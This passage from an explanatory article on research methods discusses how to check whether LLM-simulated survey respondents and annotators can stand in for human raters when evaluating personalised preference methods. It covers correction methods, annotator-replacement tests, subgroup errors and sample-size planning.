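The human answers used to train a model have to be separate from those used to measure the correction. A model fits the answers it trained on better than new ones, so a correction measured on its training answers would be too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses all the human data for both purposes. It divides the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, measures the correction on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. Its estimates were consistently more precise than those from setting aside a fixed share of the data for training.

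### How many people is a simulator worth?

A researcher may have human answers to old questions but none to a new one. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) uses the old questions to decide how far to trust simulated answers to the new one.

Suppose 40% of people would say yes to a question and a simulator says yes 60% of the time. Ten simulated answers give a wide confidence interval that probably includes 40%, but ten thousand give a narrow interval around 60% that excludes it. Huang and colleagues therefore limit the number of simulated answers. For each question that people have already answered, they check whether the interval from k simulated answers contains the human result, and they choose the largest k at which few enough intervals miss it. They also widen the intervals by a set factor and divide k by that factor to get the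 number of human respondents the simulator is equivalent to.

They explain this number by comparing the model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. In this comparison, the model contains a fixed group of people drawn at random from the population, and each query goes to one of them. Unlimited queries would reveal the group's average opinion but nothing more about the rest of the population.

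On 385 American opinion questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 real people, the most of the eight models tested. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to match how often real pupils answered correctly, every model was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. A random sample of 58 people has a margin of error of about ±13 percentage points on an evenly split yes/no question, so a simulator of that quality would be of little use for choosing between two methods a few points apart.

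The calculation also assumes that the new question resembles the old ones. In preference learning, a new method's answers must therefore resemble those on which people and the simulator have already been compared. Dietz's warning about new search systems applies here too.

### Can a model take an annotator's place?

A correction leaves the simulator's individual ratings unchanged. Researchers who want to use those ratings, for example as training data, need to know whether the model is at least as good as another human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this that needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items.

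Suppose Maureen, Colin and Ruth, the invented raters from earlier, each judge the same 100 pairs of answers. For each pair, the researcher checks whether the model or Maureen agrees better with Colin and Ruth. The better match gets a point, and both get one if they tie. Say the model gets 85 points and Maureen 80.

The researcher then adds an allowance, ε, to the model's lead because the model is cheaper than a person. An allowance of 10 points raises the lead from 5 points to 15, which is statistically significant given a standard error of about 6. Without the allowance, the 5-point lead could easily be chance. The researcher repeats this for Colin and Ruth, corrects for running several tests, and accepts the model if it beats at least half of the annotators. Calderon and colleagues tried six models, and on nine of ten datasets at least one of them passed with some prompt.

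This standard is sensible for consensus tasks, but it favours a model that agrees with the majority. If Maureen likes blunt answers and the other two don't, the model outscores her by ignoring the taste that a simulated Maureen should have. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified version for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

The test also requires the same annotators to label all the items, which they rarely do in large preference datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its procedure repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures disagreement before and after. The model passes if a statistical test shows that disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Each item still needs at least three human ratings, so the procedure would work on Community Alignment's shared prompts but not on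 most of PRISM.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%) with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each. About 100 items were often enough.

Passing the test means little when human annotators hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a kappa-like scale. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against relying on the test when agreement is below 0.2, as it was in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

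In 49 of the 71 passes, adding the model's ratings made the panel more uniform. That's welcome when measuring a quality that everyone recognises, but it may just be homogenization when the aim is to represent different people. Omar and colleagues offer a stricter version of the test for representing different people, in which a model also fails if it raises agreement too much.

### When the claim is about groups

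A correct average can hide a wrong result for a minority. Suppose three-quarters of users belong to a majority and a quarter to a minority:

| | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated win rate for method A | 68% | 40% | 61% |
| Human win rate for method A | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| After subtracting 6 points throughout | 62% | 34% | 55% |

The correction makes the overall figure exactly right, but it adds a 6-point error to the minority's figure, which the simulator had already estimated correctly.

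In the food survey, Krsteski and colleagues shifted all of a fine-tuned model's answers by the overall correction. The error fell in six of the seven groups they report, including from 13.9% to 8.7% for men, but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women.

The same can happen with tests of whether a model can replace human annotators. On a dataset of judgments about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test when it used ratings from all annotators. When the researchers ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx annotators.

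A claim about a group needs a human sample from that group. The margin of error depends on how many of its members take part, not on its share of the population. In a random panel of 200, a group that makes up 10% of the population has about 20 members, which gives a margin of about ±22 percentage points if each makes one judgment. A margin of ±7 points requires about 200 members, so the same precision for five groups requires about 1,000 people.

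Recruiting extra members of small groups is cheaper than enlarging the whole panel. The researcher corrects the ratings for each group separately, then weights the results by each group's actual share of the population. A good simulator reduces the number of people needed a little. At 80% agreement, 128 people per group would give the same precision as 200 without a simulator. But the simulator has to reach that agreement within each group, and it may well represent a minority less accurately than the majority.

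### When the claim is about individuals

The correction hardly helps with individuals. As the digital twins showed, a simulator can come close to the averages and still barely distinguish between people.

Ahn and colleagues found that, of 52 empirical studies that used simulated people's answers, 35 checked only whether the averages matched human ones, and 11 checked the spread of the answers. The other six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions, but none of them reported whether predictions made without information about the person would have been as accurate.

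Evaluating a personalised method does not always require a claim about each individual. The claim that people prefer the answers written for them to the pooled method's answers is about an average, and the correction can support it if the human raters are the users themselves. Showing that the method works for a particular user takes many judgments from that user. Even 20 judgments leave a margin of about ±22 points on that user's win rate.

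### A procedure for validation

Before collecting any ratings, researchers should specify the claim they will test, including the methods, the population, any groups of interest, and the smallest difference worth detecting, because these determine the size of the panel. If people really prefer one method 55% of the time, a study needs about 780 independent human judgments for an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they prefer it 53% of the time, the study needs about 2,200. Adding ratings from a simulator that agrees with people 65% of the time reduces the 2,200 to about 2,000, and one that agrees 80% of the time reduces it to about 1,400. The gap between personalised and pooled methods has been small among real users, so the larger numbers are more realistic.

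The next step is to sample people as well as comparisons, because one person's judgments tend to resemble one another. If 20 people make ten judgments each, and the correlation between two judgments by the same person is 0.1, the 200 judgments are equivalent to only 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.1), or about 105, independent ones. The panel should consist of people the personas represent, rather than people acting out profiles, as they did in PERSONA's human study.

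People and simulated annotators should then judge the same methods under the same conditions, as in PRISM-X, with the order of the answers shuffled for both. More than one group of people should judge some of the comparisons, because the agreement between groups shows how closely a perfect simulator could be expected to match human judgments. Zhou and colleagues used three separate groups in their customer-service study, although their participants played customers by following written instructions.

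The analysis should compare the gaps between methods as well as their ranks. A simulator can rank two methods correctly but turn a 2-point lead into a 20-point one, which could mislead anyone deciding whether to use personalisation. Each method also needs its own correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because a judge's errors can differ between models. If a simulator overrates method A by 8 points and method B by 2, applying A's correction to both leaves A's lead 6 points too large. The simplest approach is to have people compare A with B directly. If they instead compare each method with a common rival, using 200 separate judgments per method, the difference between the two win rates has a margin of error of about ±10 points.

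Finally, researchers need to repeat the human check whenever either the simulator or the methods change. A newer or more specialised simulator is not always better. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained to act as users or to write more like people. The models scored between 46.9 and 67.2 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while an ordinary Qwen model with seven billion parameters scored 69.5.
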